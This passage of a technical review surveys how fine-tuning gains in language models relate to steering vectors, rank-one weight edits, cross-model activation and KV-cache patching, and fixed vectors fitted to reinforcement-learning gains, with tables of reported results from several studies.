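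For a single matrix with a fixed input, the derivative is ΔWz and its average is ΔWμ, the constant part of the shift. With several layers, the derivative also includes shifts from upstream, but it leaves out interactions between changes. If an upstream shift δ and a later weight change ΔW both grow in proportion to s, the term ΔWδ grows in proportion to s², so its derivative at s = 0 is zero. The method can therefore entirely miss an effect that occurs only when two layers' changes are combined.

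The conversion has two sources of error. The first is curvature, which occurs when the hidden state doesn't move in a straight line as s increases. Kunda and colleagues bound this error by s²/2 times the sum, over the coordinates of the hidden state, of each coordinate's largest second derivative. The second is variation between inputs, since averaging gives all of them the same vector. The average squared distance between the individual derivatives and their mean is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input.

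The one-number MLP shows both errors. If a LoRA raises w_g and w_u from 1 to 1.5, then scaling the LoRA by s makes the output (1 + 0.5s)²x² for positive x. At x = 2, the full LoRA raises the output from 4 to 9, a shift of 5, but the derivative at s = 0 is only 4. At x = 1, the shift is 1.25 and the derivative is 1. The steering vector is the average derivative, 2.5, which is half the actual shift at x = 2 and twice the shift at x = 1. Curvature accounts for 1 of the 2.5 shortfall at x = 2, and averaging accounts for the other 1.5.

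Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, which modifies a set of LoRAs to make them convert more accurately. It adds small correction matrices that apply only when two or more behaviours are switched on, and adjusts their strength partly to reduce curvature and variation between inputs. Results without these corrections are a better test of whether one can convert an ordinary LoRA.

The researchers trained LoRAs for three answer styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. They switched on each combination of styles and used classifiers to check whether the answers followed the requested styles. With vectors at one layer, adherence averaged 42.6% across three models, or 46.4% with HeRD-Merging. The best of the existing steering methods they tested reached 30.3%, and adding mean differences between contrasting examples reached 27.4%. The LoRAs reached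 78.2%, or 79.9% with HeRD-Merging, but they act at all layers, so the table also includes vectors at all layers, without the HeRD corrections.

| Model | LoRAs | Converted vectors, all layers | Converted vectors, one layer | Best existing steering method, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 31.3% |

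Most of the average advantage over existing steering comes from Qwen. On Mistral and Gemma, the advantage is 1.5 points or less, and even vectors at every layer produce less than half the LoRAs' adherence. These percentages include cases where the base model would have used the style anyway, so they don't measure the share of the LoRAs' effect that the vectors recover.

Analogies account for much of the difference between models. The LoRAs produced them 77.5% of the time on Mistral and 62.3% on Gemma, while vectors at all layers produced them only 0.3% of the time on both. This may be because an analogy has to fit the question, and a fixed vector contains no information about the question. But on Qwen the vectors reached 69.8%, against 82.8% for the LoRAs, perhaps because Qwen can already construct suitable analogies and the vectors only have to trigger them. All three behaviours are styles,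 so the experiment doesn't show whether a gain in problem-solving could also be converted.

### From a steering vector to a weight change

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, building a weight change from a steering vector without any fine-tuning.

They give the model questions along with instructions that encourage or discourage a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A second language model filters out responses that are incoherent or don't fit the instruction. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of responses, which they rescale to length one and call s̄. For a matrix W whose average input is μ, the weight change is

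ΔW = αs̄qᵀ, where q = Σᵢ sign(μᵀvᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

W's singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions vᵢ and the factor σᵢ by which W stretches each one. The signs ensure that qᵀμ is never negative, so the edit doesn't push the average input away from the trait. s̄qᵀ is the same size as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, so setting α to 0.04 changes W by 4% of its size.

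For an input z, this rank-one edit adds α(qᵀz)s̄ to the output. If W stretches the first input coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and the average input μ is (2, −1), then q is (3, −1). The edit moves the output for μ by 7α along s̄, leaves the output for (1, 3) unchanged, and moves the output for (−1, 0) by 3α in the opposite direction. The edit is therefore not equivalent to the steering vector it came from, whereas a change to the bias would be. The steering vector determines only s̄, and a different q could produce the same average push but distribute it differently across inputs.

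The edit of Perin and colleagues also differs from amplifying a direction that is already present, because it can introduce a missing feature. The amount it adds depends on q, not on how much of s̄ is already there. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* points out that amplification can't introduce a missing feature, because there is nothing to scale up.

Perin and colleagues applied the edit to the attention output matrices in a range of layers, mostly middle ones. They compared it with the fixed vector and with a weight change from fine-tuning on responses that display the trait. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it displayed the trait. The last column gives the rank-one edit's increase in score as a share of the fine-tuned model's increase.

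| Model and trait | Base | Fixed vector | Rank-one edit | Fine-tuned | Edit's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 105% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 94.6 | 89.6 | 106% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 83% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 74.0 | 141% |
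| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 60.1 | 153% |

The edit changed Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by at most 0.15 points, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a math test, by up to 3.7 points. Subtracting the weight change also suppressed traits. When instructions urged Llama to be evil, its evil score was 95.4 without any edit, 58.7 after the researchers subtracted the steering vector, and 0.5 after they subtracted the weight change.

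The fixed vector acted at one layer in these comparisons and the edit at several, so Perin and colleagues also compared the two at layer 16 alone, over a range of strengths. The edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait and MMLU accuracy, which they attribute to encoding the intervention in the weights. But adding α(qᵀz)s̄ to the output while the model runs would have exactly the same effect without changing the weights. The advantage must therefore come from how the edit's push varies across tokens and inputs.

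### What a successful conversion can establish

A successful conversion shows that the original change has a close substitute, but not that training worked the same way. In the one-number MLP, raising either w_d or w_g from 1 to 2 doubles the output for positive inputs. Any addition after the MLP that imitates one of these changes imitates the other equally well, so we can't infer from its success which weight training changed.

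The edits of Perin and colleagues illustrate the problem, because they use no information from a fine-tuned model. A recovered share of 105% is therefore little evidence of how fine-tuning produced the same trait. One could investigate that by checking whether the fine-tuned model's activations shift along s̄, and whether the model still shows the trait with that direction removed.

The vectors of Kunda and colleagues are more closely connected to training because they come from the LoRA itself. They succeed on Qwen, which shows that the average first-order part of the LoRA's effect is enough to produce much of the behaviour there. This part is not enough on Gemma, where the vectors fail to produce analogies, though a fitted vector might still succeed.

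Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and an activation adapter together on Winogrande and found that the two produced shifts in similar directions. Their analysis suggests that this happens because both learn from the same remaining errors early in training, so they tend to learn the same output directions. They also tested a constraint that forced the adapter to write in directions perpendicular to the LoRA's. Qwen3-4B scored 38.8% on GSM8K with this constraint and 37.9% without it. The small difference may be noise, but overlap between the two changes was evidently not necessary for this level of performance.

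## Placing the fine-tuned model's activations in the base model

Cross-model activation patching copies activations that the fine-tuned model computes into the base model. Researchers can learn more from it about how training produced the gain than they can from conversion, which builds a substitute for a weight change. In ordinary activation patching, researchers run one model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run to the other. Prakash and colleagues instead ran both models on the same input and copied activations between them.

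### The procedure

The experimenter stores the fine-tuned model's activation at a chosen place, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, and writes it over the base model's activation there. The base model's own weights then finish the computation, and its score over all the test questions gives the recovered share. To copy only a subspace, with P the matrix that projects onto it, one replaces the base activation h with

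Ph′ + (I − P)h

where h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation. The coordinates inside the subspace then come from the fine-tuned model and everything else stays as it was.

*Test, then Route* (2026) uses the same fraction for patching within one model, but measures the gap between the model's raw scores for two possible answers instead of accuracy. It counts a changed answer only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, because a patch that disrupts the model's predictions can also change the answer.

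Copying too many activations makes the test trivial. If fine-tuning changed only the first few layers, copying the whole residual stream after those layers at every token must reproduce the fine-tuned model's output, because the remaining weights are identical. Informative experiments copy less, such as one group of heads, a few directions or some of the tokens.

A base model given a fine-tuned model's activations may also behave like neither model. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. In one test on Apertus, the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, but the base model scored −0.48 when given some of the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations, so the swap moved its score past the fine-tuned model's. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this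 in a study of addition. The researchers copy activations across models twice, once from the same problem and once from a problem with the opposite carry, and count only the difference between the results. Any disruption caused by copying across models should affect both results and largely cancel.

### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash and colleagues used box-tracking prompts that end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The two arithmetic-tuned models were Goat-7B, which uses a LoRA, and FLoat-7B, in which training could change the original weights. The researchers also tested Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations. It scored 67%, only a point above Llama-7B, so it had almost no gain to explain.

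In Llama-7B, the researchers traced the task to 72 attention heads in four groups. The first two groups gather information about where the queried box appears in the list. The third group, the position transmitters, passes this information to the last token, where the fourth group, the value fetchers, uses it to find the object and copy it to the output.

Copying the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned model brought Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned level, but most of the computation is already complete when these heads produce their outputs. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially, and this result is more informative. Those outputs carry a position rather than the answer, so the base model's own value fetchers still had to find the object with their original weights. Part of the base model's trouble was therefore that its value fetchers received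 poor position information.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism. This is a fair summary, but fine-tuning also brought in heads from outside the base model's circuit. The circuits they found in the two arithmetic models have 175 heads each and only roughly contain the base circuit's 72. The patch also doesn't identify the weights responsible for the improvement. Sun and colleagues warn that these may be upstream of the heads whose activations were copied.

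### Adding months

Todd and colleagues provide the most detailed test of whether a particular representation accounts for a fine-tuning gain. Their months test has 1,074 questions, such as which month is four months after June. Llama-3.1-8B seems to answer by ordinary addition, treating June as 6, adding 4 and converting the sum to a month. It represents these numbers on circles with different periods. On a circle with period 10, the number v is at angle 2πv/10, so 3 and 13 are at the same point. Each circle lies in a plane of the residual stream, called a Fourier plane, which researchers can locate by training linear probes.

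Both of their LoRAs changed the MLP of a single early layer. The task LoRA was trained on correct answers. The geometry LoRA's objective used only the last token's activations at layer 18 and rewarded tidy circles there, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, for both the starting month and the offset (the number of months to add). These circles lie in eight planes, but the period-2 planes need only one dimension each because the sine is zero at every whole number, so the objective covered 14 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

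Copying those 14 coordinates raised the base model's score only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Todd and colleagues then chose directions by how much the two models' activations differed along them. For every question, they subtracted the base activation from the fine-tuned one. They stacked the differences in a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their size.

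| Directions copied at layer 18 | Accuracy, task LoRA as source | Recovered share | Accuracy, geometry LoRA as source | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 50% | 49.2% | 35% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 59% | 53.7% | 47% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 82% | 68.9% | 88% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 98% | 73.0% | 99% |
| None (fine-tuned model itself) | 71.9% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% |

Sixty-four random directions gave 37.2%. Todd and colleagues say that 16 directions recover about 91–94% of fine-tuned performance, but that figure is a ratio of accuracies. The recovered shares of the improvement are 82% and 88%, still far above the 3% from the 14 supervised dimensions, a subspace of almost the same size.

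### Why the trained representation did not carry the gain

To find out what the 16 directions contain, Todd and colleagues grouped the questions by starting month, by offset and by the sum of the two. The offset looked like a better candidate than the sum because it accounted for 73% of the variation in the activation differences for the task LoRA and 64% for the geometry LoRA, compared with 47% and 44% for the sum.

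Before patching the fine-tuned model's coordinates into the base model, the researchers replaced each question's coordinates with the average over all questions that had the same sum. The base model then scored 62.9% with the task LoRA's averages and 60.5% with the geometry LoRA's. With averages over questions that had the same offset, it scored only 38.5% and 22.2%, respectively. The gain seems to come mainly from a better representation of the sum, although the offset explains more of what changed.

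This helps explain how an objective that covers only the starting month and the offset can improve the answers. Suppose the question asks for the month 30 months after January, and the early layers store the offset as 32. Later layers copy this number to where the objective measures it, and they also add it to January's 1 to get 33, which gives September. Changing the copy from 32 to 30 at layer 18 leaves the sum at 33. Retraining an early layer to store 30 corrects both the copy and the sum, so the model answers July.

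The real computation is messier than this, but other results are consistent with this account. Todd and colleagues found that task LoRAs worked when placed at layer 14 or earlier but hardly helped after that, as expected if the correction has to happen before the model finishes adding. The choice of planes also mattered for training, since a LoRA trained to form circles in random planes scored 28.4%, worse than the base model. The representation was therefore a good training target, even though copying it had no effect.

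Fine-tuning also sharpened the circles for the sum, but the 14 copied coordinates did not include the planes of those circles, so the failed patch doesn't rule out that the gain passes through circular patterns of some kind. It also doesn't rule out that the sharper circles for the month and offset help in combination with other changes.

A second task gave a similar result. Llama had to insert line breaks into text wrapped to a fixed width, and missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. A task LoRA reduced this error to 4.6 characters. A geometry LoRA reduced it to 7.3 by tidying a three-dimensional helix at layer 5 that represents the number of characters since the last break. Copying the helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the base model reduced the base model's error only to 12.9.

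The difference between the models was also harder to compress here. The table shows the results of copying the geometry LoRA's top difference directions at layer 5.

| Directions copied at layer 5 | Average error (characters) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.1 | −42% |
| 64 | 13.6 | −2% |
| 256 | 11.4 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 9.3 | 68% |
| All 4,096 | 7.3 | 100% |

The last row had to be 100% because this LoRA changes nothing after layer 5. At layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions recovered about 68% of the gain. The number of directions needed therefore depends on the layer, so a count such as "16 directions" doesn't describe the gain unless the layers are also given.

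### Copying what the model stored about the prompt

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) asks whether a fine-tuned model behaves differently because it processes the prompt differently or because it generates the answer differently. A transformer stores each token's attention keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through these keys and values.

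The researchers trained LoRAs for 12 behaviours on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had the base model generate answers from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model from the base model's cache. They copied the cache for the whole prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and every generated token. The last option requires running both models throughout the answer.

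| Kind of behaviour | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing everything, reasoning step by step | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions: harmful advice, agreeing with false claims | Often shows it, especially when the copy includes the last prompt token | Mostly loses it |
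| Capabilities: extracting records, parsing sentences into a formal notation, transcribing pronunciation | Mostly fails, with partial success at pronunciation | Mostly keeps it, unless the copy includes generated tokens |

After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the base model. With the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and answer, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, so the recovered share was 67%.

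Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA fine-tuning may work like learned steering in these cases, changing the representation of the prompt so that it triggers behaviour the base model can already produce. Ordinary instructions can also elicit all the conventions, which fits this account. For the capabilities, the base model would need the changed weights while it writes the answer. A cache may still be able to carry a capability, despite the failed transfers. Loos and Eberle point to other work in which caches optimised for the purpose match fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

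When the fine-tuned models parsed sentences with the base cache for both prompt and answer, 17–41% of their outputs collapsed into repetition. Some of the apparent loss of ability in this removal result therefore comes from the hybrid model breaking down.

How much a fine-tuned model relies on its cache also depends on how it was trained. When a LoRA version of Qwen2.5 used the base model's cache for every prompt token except the last, it stopped answering in German if it had been trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower. At 10⁻⁴, 64% of its answers were still in German, and at 2 × 10⁻⁴, 86% were. The learning rate made little difference in the opposite transfer, where the base model used the LoRA model's cache and answered in German 78–97% of the time. The LoRA model's cache was therefore sufficient for German answers throughout this range but necessary only at the lower rates, so two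 models can behave the same way but differ in whether they need the altered cache to do so.

Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate weakened even the first result. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned model answered in German at least 97% of the time, but the base model, given that model's cache, did so only 21% of the time.

### A claim that alignment sits in one layer

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) applied cross-model patching to human preferences. He compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with one response that people preferred and one they rejected. The score was the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying activations one layer at a time had the largest effects in the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16. At layer 9, Chaudhury also kept only four principal components of the fine-tuned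 activations and got an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. He concludes that alignment from preference training is localised and low-rank.

The patching suggests that middle layers matter in this pair of models, but the evidence for a four-dimensional representation is weak. The four components summarise the fine-tuned activations themselves, not their difference from the base activations, so they may mostly capture what the two models have in common. Their share of the variance is about 15% in the text but 98.6% in the table. Four numbers per token can also hold little of a response's content, so the score may be measuring something cruder than preference.

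A separate regression gives layer 8 the only nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But the coefficient is −0.18, so prompts with a larger activation shift at layer 8 tended to gain less. The kind of training the result describes is also unclear, because a figure labels the source model as preference-trained while the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhury acknowledges that one model family and part of one dataset are a narrow basis for general claims.

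### Can a patch open a pathway that the model does not use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying only a few directions of an activation, called subspace patching, can have the expected effect on a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway. This problem doesn't arise when one copies a component's whole activation. The paper's analysis covers one model on two inputs, but the algebra also applies to two models on one input.

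Suppose an activation has two coordinates and later layers use only the second. The base model computes (−1, 0) and the fine-tuned model computes (1, 0). Copying the whole fine-tuned activation into the base model doesn't affect the output, because only the first coordinate changes. Copying only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 does affect it. This component is −1/√2 in the base model and 1/√2 in the fine-tuned model, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1) to the base activation, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never takes in either model, and the output changes. An analyst who tried only this patch would think that v carried the effect of fine-tuning.

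The patch can also be seen as breaking a cancellation. The shift from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) is (2, 0), which equals (1, 1) + (1, −1). These two parts have opposite effects on the output, and the patch copies only one of them.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are common among the hidden values of an MLP. An MLP usually has several times more hidden values than outputs, so its last matrix ignores many directions, and a search for effective patches can combine one of these with a dormant direction. They found an example in a task where a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A single direction in one MLP seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They also show that such a patch is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so editing a matrix can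 successfully change a fact even if that matrix never stored it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They credit the examples with advancing the field, but attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is mostly about when the word "illusion" applies, and the arithmetic above holds either way. A simple precaution is to copy the whole activation as well. If only the partial patch has an effect, that patch may have activated a dormant pathway.

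Todd and colleagues' month results are less vulnerable to this problem than results from a searched-for direction would be, because they selected directions by the size of the activation difference, not by their effect on accuracy. A direction along which the two models never differ contributes nothing to the matrix of differences, so it can't be part of the directions they copied. A patch could still change a coordinate on a question where fine-tuning doesn't change it. But they also worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely, and accuracy approached the fine-tuned level as they copied more directions.

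The line-breaking results do show a cancellation. Copying 16 directions raised the error from 13.5 to 16.1 characters, while copying the whole shift lowered it to 7.3, so part of the shift was harmful on its own and the rest more than offset that harm.

### What the fine-tuned model still has to supply

A successful patch identifies only a route by which the gain reaches the output, because the fine-tuned weights still compute the copied activation for each input. Replacing these activations with stored averages would reduce this dependence. The averages by sum that Todd and colleagues used come close to this. There are 95 possible sums, so one could store 95 sets of 16 coordinates and never run the fine-tuned model again. These averages recovered 75% of the task LoRA's gain and 65% of the geometry LoRA's. But the rule for choosing an average requires the sum, so the rule now contains the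 difficult part of the task, and anyone who knows the sum can get the month by subtracting twelves.

The averages also slightly inflate the recovered shares, because each covers at most 12 questions, including the one being tested. Taking the coordinates from a different question with the same sum instead lowered the shares to 66% and 54%.

A single direction recovers half of the task LoRA's gain, but this doesn't necessarily favour a fixed vector. The distance along the direction comes from the fine-tuned model and can vary from question to question, as it can with a rank-one weight change. Averaging that distance over all the questions would help to show whether a constant is enough, but Todd and colleagues tested only averages specific to a sum, an offset or a starting month.

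KV-cache patching offers a more promising case. Many prompts begin with a system prompt, an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the cache entries for the system prompt don't depend on what the user asks next. One could compute them once with the fine-tuned model and reuse them in the base model for every question. They would be larger than a steering vector because they include keys and values at every layer.

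Loos and Eberle extended the copied part of the cache one token at a time and measured how close the target model's predictions were to those of each original model. On Qwen2.5, the base model's predictions moved quickly toward the fine-tuned model's during the system prompt for several behaviours, including answering in German and writing in lowercase. Their measure is

D_B / (D_F + D_B)

where D_B and D_F are the distances of the patched model's predictions from those of the base and fine-tuned models. It is 0 when the predictions match the base model's and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model's. Predictions that are equally far from both also score 0.5, however bad they are, so a rise doesn't guarantee that the base model would write in German.

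Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these experiments. For conventions and dispositions, the measure was still between 0.02 and 0.17 after the researchers copied the cache up to the end of the user's question. Nearly all the change came when they also copied the entries for the few formatting tokens that follow. Those tokens are the same in every prompt, but the model processes them after the question, so their cache entries can depend on it. The fine-tuned model would therefore have to read each new question to produce them.

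## Fixed vectors that reproduce reinforcement-learning gains

The strongest evidence that fixed vectors can reproduce a gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some researchers train vectors on the reward without changing the model's weights. Others fit vectors to the outputs of a model that reinforcement learning has already improved. Both methods can match the score of ordinary training, but only the second involves a model with the weight change that needs explaining.

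### Training vectors in place of weights

In their bias-only experiments, Sinii and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRAs on each layer's MLP. The table shows the share of the gain recovered by these LoRAs and by the steering vectors when the training and test problems come from the same set.

| Model | GSM8K, vectors | GSM8K, LoRA | MATH, vectors | MATH, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 97% | 116% | 121% |
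| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 88% | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 97% | 80% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 91% | 92% | 90% |

The vectors recover at least 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning in all eight tests. Where they fall short of full fine-tuning, LoRA does too, though usually by less. On the instruction-tuned Llama, LoRA does slightly worse than the vectors. These results contradict Sinii and colleagues' claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap. If it did, that would suggest that the vectors lack only token-by-token control.

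Much of this gain may not be mathematical ability. Training rewarded a correct answer only if the model put it in a marked box, and the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 1% on GSM8K. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.6% and 51.9% for the same two models, using different prompts, a language model as grader, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. From these baselines, the vectors would account for about 80% of the gain on GSM8K for each model, though this figure is rough because it mixes scores from two studies.

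The choice of decoding method also matters in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Sinii and colleagues tested models by sampling, which means choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over six sets of competition and university problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% before training, 43.8% after full fine-tuning and 42.9% with a vector at every layer, so the vectors reproduced 97% of the gain from fine-tuning. But the untrained model already scored 24.8% with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. That is 36% of the gain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy decoding alone produced two thirds of the gain. Part of the improvement from training, with weights or with vectors, comes from stopping the model from choosing unlikely tokens.

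Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained similar vectors without using correct answers. The model attempted each problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward if it agreed with the most common answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.9% to 76.7% with vectors and 77.0% with full fine-tuning, so the vectors recovered 99% of the fine-tuning gain. The mathematics-tuned version rose from 56.0% to 79.5% with vectors and 83.8% with full fine-tuning, a recovery of 85%. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors scored 69.3% on the first model and 78.8% on the second, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how well a method performs.

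The models were trained and tested on the same 500 problems, although the training did not use the answers. Vakada and colleagues therefore froze the vectors and tested them on 4,500 other MATH problems. One model improved from 46.3% to 70.9% and the other from 52.5% to 75.4%, so the vectors also worked on other problems of this kind.

### A vector that chooses the first word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at one layer at a time to find out what each one does. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best vectors were in the middle layers and raised the score to about 40%, achieving 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer raised the score to 29.4%, about half of the gain. Its effect is the easiest to understand because no layer comes after it, so it can only change which token the model picks next.

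To pick a token, the model multiplies its final activation by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which the model converts to a probability. Apart from a rescaling step, adding a steering vector s to the activation therefore adds uᵀs to the logit of the token whose row is u. Sinii and colleagues compared the last-layer vector with every row and found that it aligned best with the row for "To", with a cosine of 0.37.

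The effect of adding a fixed amount to a token's logit depends on how likely the token already was. If a vector adds 2 to the logit of "To" and nothing to the others, it multiplies the odds of "To" by about 7.4. This raises a probability of 20% to 65%, but leaves a probability of 0.01% below 0.1%. So the vector should matter mostly at the start of an answer, where "To" is already a likely word, and do little in the middle of a calculation. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were indeed for "To" as the first word.

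Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. The base model improved by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the last-layer vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The base model could already solve these problems if its answer began the right way, so we need neither a vector nor a weight change to explain this part of the improvement.

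The effect is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its vector promotes "Step", with a cosine of only 0.12, and recovers a modest part of the gain. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector keeps acting after the first word and disturbs later steps. Training on a different set of problems produced vectors that favour the same two words.

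### The vector one layer earlier

The vector at Qwen's next-to-last layer scored 36.9%, recovering about three quarters of the gain. It passes through one more block, so Sinii and colleagues added it at different points in that block to see which parts its effect depends on. When they added it after the whole block, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, it kept over half of its gain, so the MLP is responsible for much of the difference between this vector and the last-layer one.

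Most of the rest passes through the values of a single attention head. Adding the vector only to the input of that head's value projection closed the gap, while adding it to the queries or keys had almost no effect. Steering the values, like changing the value bias, is nearly the same as adding a second constant before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point scored 38.8%.

This vector also promotes "To", but later in the answer it favours words such as "calculations" where the base model would write "solution", as well as new lines and the symbols that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues think the change of words may keep the model from ending its answer too early. In Llama, the effect seems to involve more than one attention head, and they could not trace it to any single one.

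Quite different vectors can produce similar gains. The shift that an early-layer vector causes at later layers is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. By the final layer, though, vectors from every layer except the last cause similar average shifts, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's shift has a cosine of only about 0.21 with theirs.

### Vectors that a classifier switches on

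Some changes may need different vectors at different moments. Venhoff and colleagues studied thinking models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They had each model solve problems and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation with a few active features, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

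For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector to make the base model more likely to predict the thinking model's next token, using positions where the two models' predictions differed. To answer a new question, they ran both models. When both predicted the same next token, the hybrid output that token. When the predictions differed, the autoencoder assigned the thinking model's activation to a category, and the base model generated the next token with that category's vector added. A small trained network set the vector's strength.

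On average, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gain for four models trained by reinforcement learning, across GSM8K, MATH-500 and other MATH problems. For models trained by distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's answers, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. Their table gives 8.5% for the four distilled models, and 11% if QwQ-32B, which was distilled and then trained by reinforcement learning, is included. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrid for the reinforcement-learning model recovered 94% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH-500, compared with 32% and 15% for the distilled model.

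Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning models show that the parts of the hybrid matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain for both models. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. Steering at random positions recovered −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

In the reinforcement-learning hybrids, only about 5–12% of the tokens received a vector. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this is too little information to supply correct answers. The small share of steered tokens isn't enough to show this. Steering 6% of a 400-token answer involves 24 choices among 15 categories, which could convey about 94 bits, while a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. A better argument is that the categories are kinds of reasoning step, and there is no obvious way to encode a number with them.

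Choosing when to apply these vectors requires running the thinking model on every token, so the vectors alone are not a portable representation. It remains open whether a simpler rule that uses only the base model's activations could produce the same choices.

### Fitting vectors to image and video generators

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, start from models that others had already fine-tuned, and ask how much of each gain a constant can reproduce. Their models are diffusion transformers, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model works on a compressed version of the image. If x₀ is the finished image and ε is noise, the state at noise level t is

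xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At each step, the transformer takes xₜ and the prompt as input and outputs a velocity, v, which determines how the state changes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the models in the study, takes 40 steps from t = 1 to t = 0. At every step it runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference between the two velocities so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

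The researchers add one vector to every text token and another to every image token after each block. They use separate vectors for the two runs and for early and late steps. These choices depend only on the sampling procedure, so the vectors are the same for every prompt and starting noise. The 188 vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA whose effect they imitate.

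To find the vectors, Meral and colleagues generate images with the fine-tuned model and add noise to them again. They then adjust the vectors s so that the steered base model's velocity matches the fine-tuned model's velocity v_RL on the same noisy image and prompt y. The quantity they minimise is

L(s) = average of |v_s(xₜ, t, y) − v_RL(xₜ, t, y)|²

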